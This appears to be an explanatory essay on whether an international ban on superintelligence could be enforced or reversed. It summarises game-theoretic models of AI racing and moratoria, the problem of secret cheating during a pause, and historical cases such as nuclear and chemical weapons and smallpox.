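Someone who steals an AI model gets the skill that training put into it, unlike someone who steals a nuclear bomb design and still has to find people with the skill to build it. Letting AI researchers retire would therefore give little protection once a dangerous model had spread. The closest equivalent to bomb-makers' skill is in the chip industry, where a few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips and new manufacturing methods have taken decades to mature. If governments closed those factories and let the staff disperse, successors might need a very long time to reopen access.

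Barnett classifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in methods and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers a country's refusal to admit inspectors reversible, because its leaders may change their minds. These ratings are his own judgements, but the difference seems real. A government that tracks chips now can still decide later whether to permit superintelligence, but it loses that choice once a dangerous model has spread.

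### Whether rivals would stop

Even if a ban could be enforced, governments would have to want it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two self-interested states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, and one co-author, Anthony Aguirre, wants to bar such systems.

In the model, each state makes a single choice between pausing and racing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses and wins keeps control for certain. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* measures how much more the winner gets. Losing control costs both states *C*. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let σ measure technological uncertainty. If its rival pauses, the state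 does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1.

If its rival races, the state does best to pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Suppose the states are level (*q* = 1/2), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and σ is 0.1. The two thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect.

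If one state is ahead, the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This happens for *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6 if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less. When the states are level and *W* is 0.7, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers both thresholds.

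On these figures, a government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would put *C* far above 8.9 and would pause without trusting anyone else to do so. The obstacle would then be disbelief in the danger rather than competition between governments. Roussel and colleagues argue that belief in the danger is growing, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so the institutes are weak evidence of what a government would give up.

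The model also leaves out much of what makes a moratorium difficult. It assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad, and that neither can race in secret after promising to pause. More importantly, it assumes that the contest continues when both states pause, and that one of them still develops superintelligence safely and wins. The results therefore apply to a moratorium that governments expect to end, and do not show that a state would agree to give up superintelligence forever, since it would then have no prospect of a safe win.

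*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines secret racing during a pause. Gan assumes that two countries have paused but that their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that cheats later in the pause can use more chips and catch up faster, so its rival has less time to respond. In his example, compute doubles every six months. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years in. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for closer monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving its cost would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. These figures are illustrative and based on assumed payoffs, but they give reason to worry about Plan A, which would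 pause AI for five years. They also suggest that an agreement would last longer if it limited chips as well as training.

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) accepts that a permanent, worldwide freeze would be the safest course, but says that it "cannot be reliably enforced" in a world without a common authority. She points out that development continued after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. But that letter had no inspectors or penalties behind it, so its failure is weak evidence that a treaty with both would fail. American and Soviet leaders accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other.

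Her claim is much stronger if "reliably" means without a single serious breach. The chemical weapons treaty has not met that standard, though destroying 72,000 tonnes of agents has made the world safer. A treaty against uncontrolled AI might have to meet it, because one breach could cause a catastrophe.

### Delay, denial and return

| Case | How long access has stayed closed | What reopening would take |
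|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Since about 1990 | New material, facilities and trained staff |
| Declared chemical weapons | Since their destruction, with known breaches | Production by an existing chemical industry |
| Smallpox virus outside two laboratories | Since 1984, apart from forgotten vials | Permission to share the stocks, or synthesis if they are gone |
| Mirror bacteria | Never open | Funding and perhaps a decade of research |
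| AI above a compute limit | No worldwide limit yet | A change in the law, if the chips remain |
| An AI model with published weights | Cannot be closed | Nothing |

No one in these cases has permanently kept a technology from a determined state. The need for scarce materials and tacit knowledge can shut out small groups for a long time, but it mostly just delays a state with money and scientists. Laws work on governments willing to obey them, and inspections help when a violation requires something large or slow to build.

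The ways of closing off access that are easiest to reverse are also the easiest to break, so people who want a revisable ban have to decide how long to delay honest successors in order to have time to stop dishonest ones. As with buried nuclear waste, the best compromise is probably to leave something that successors can restart only slowly and in public view. This would work reasonably well for uranium enrichment and chip-making, but not for virus recipes or model weights. Access to those is most reliably closed off before anyone has made them, which is also when people know least about what they would be giving up.
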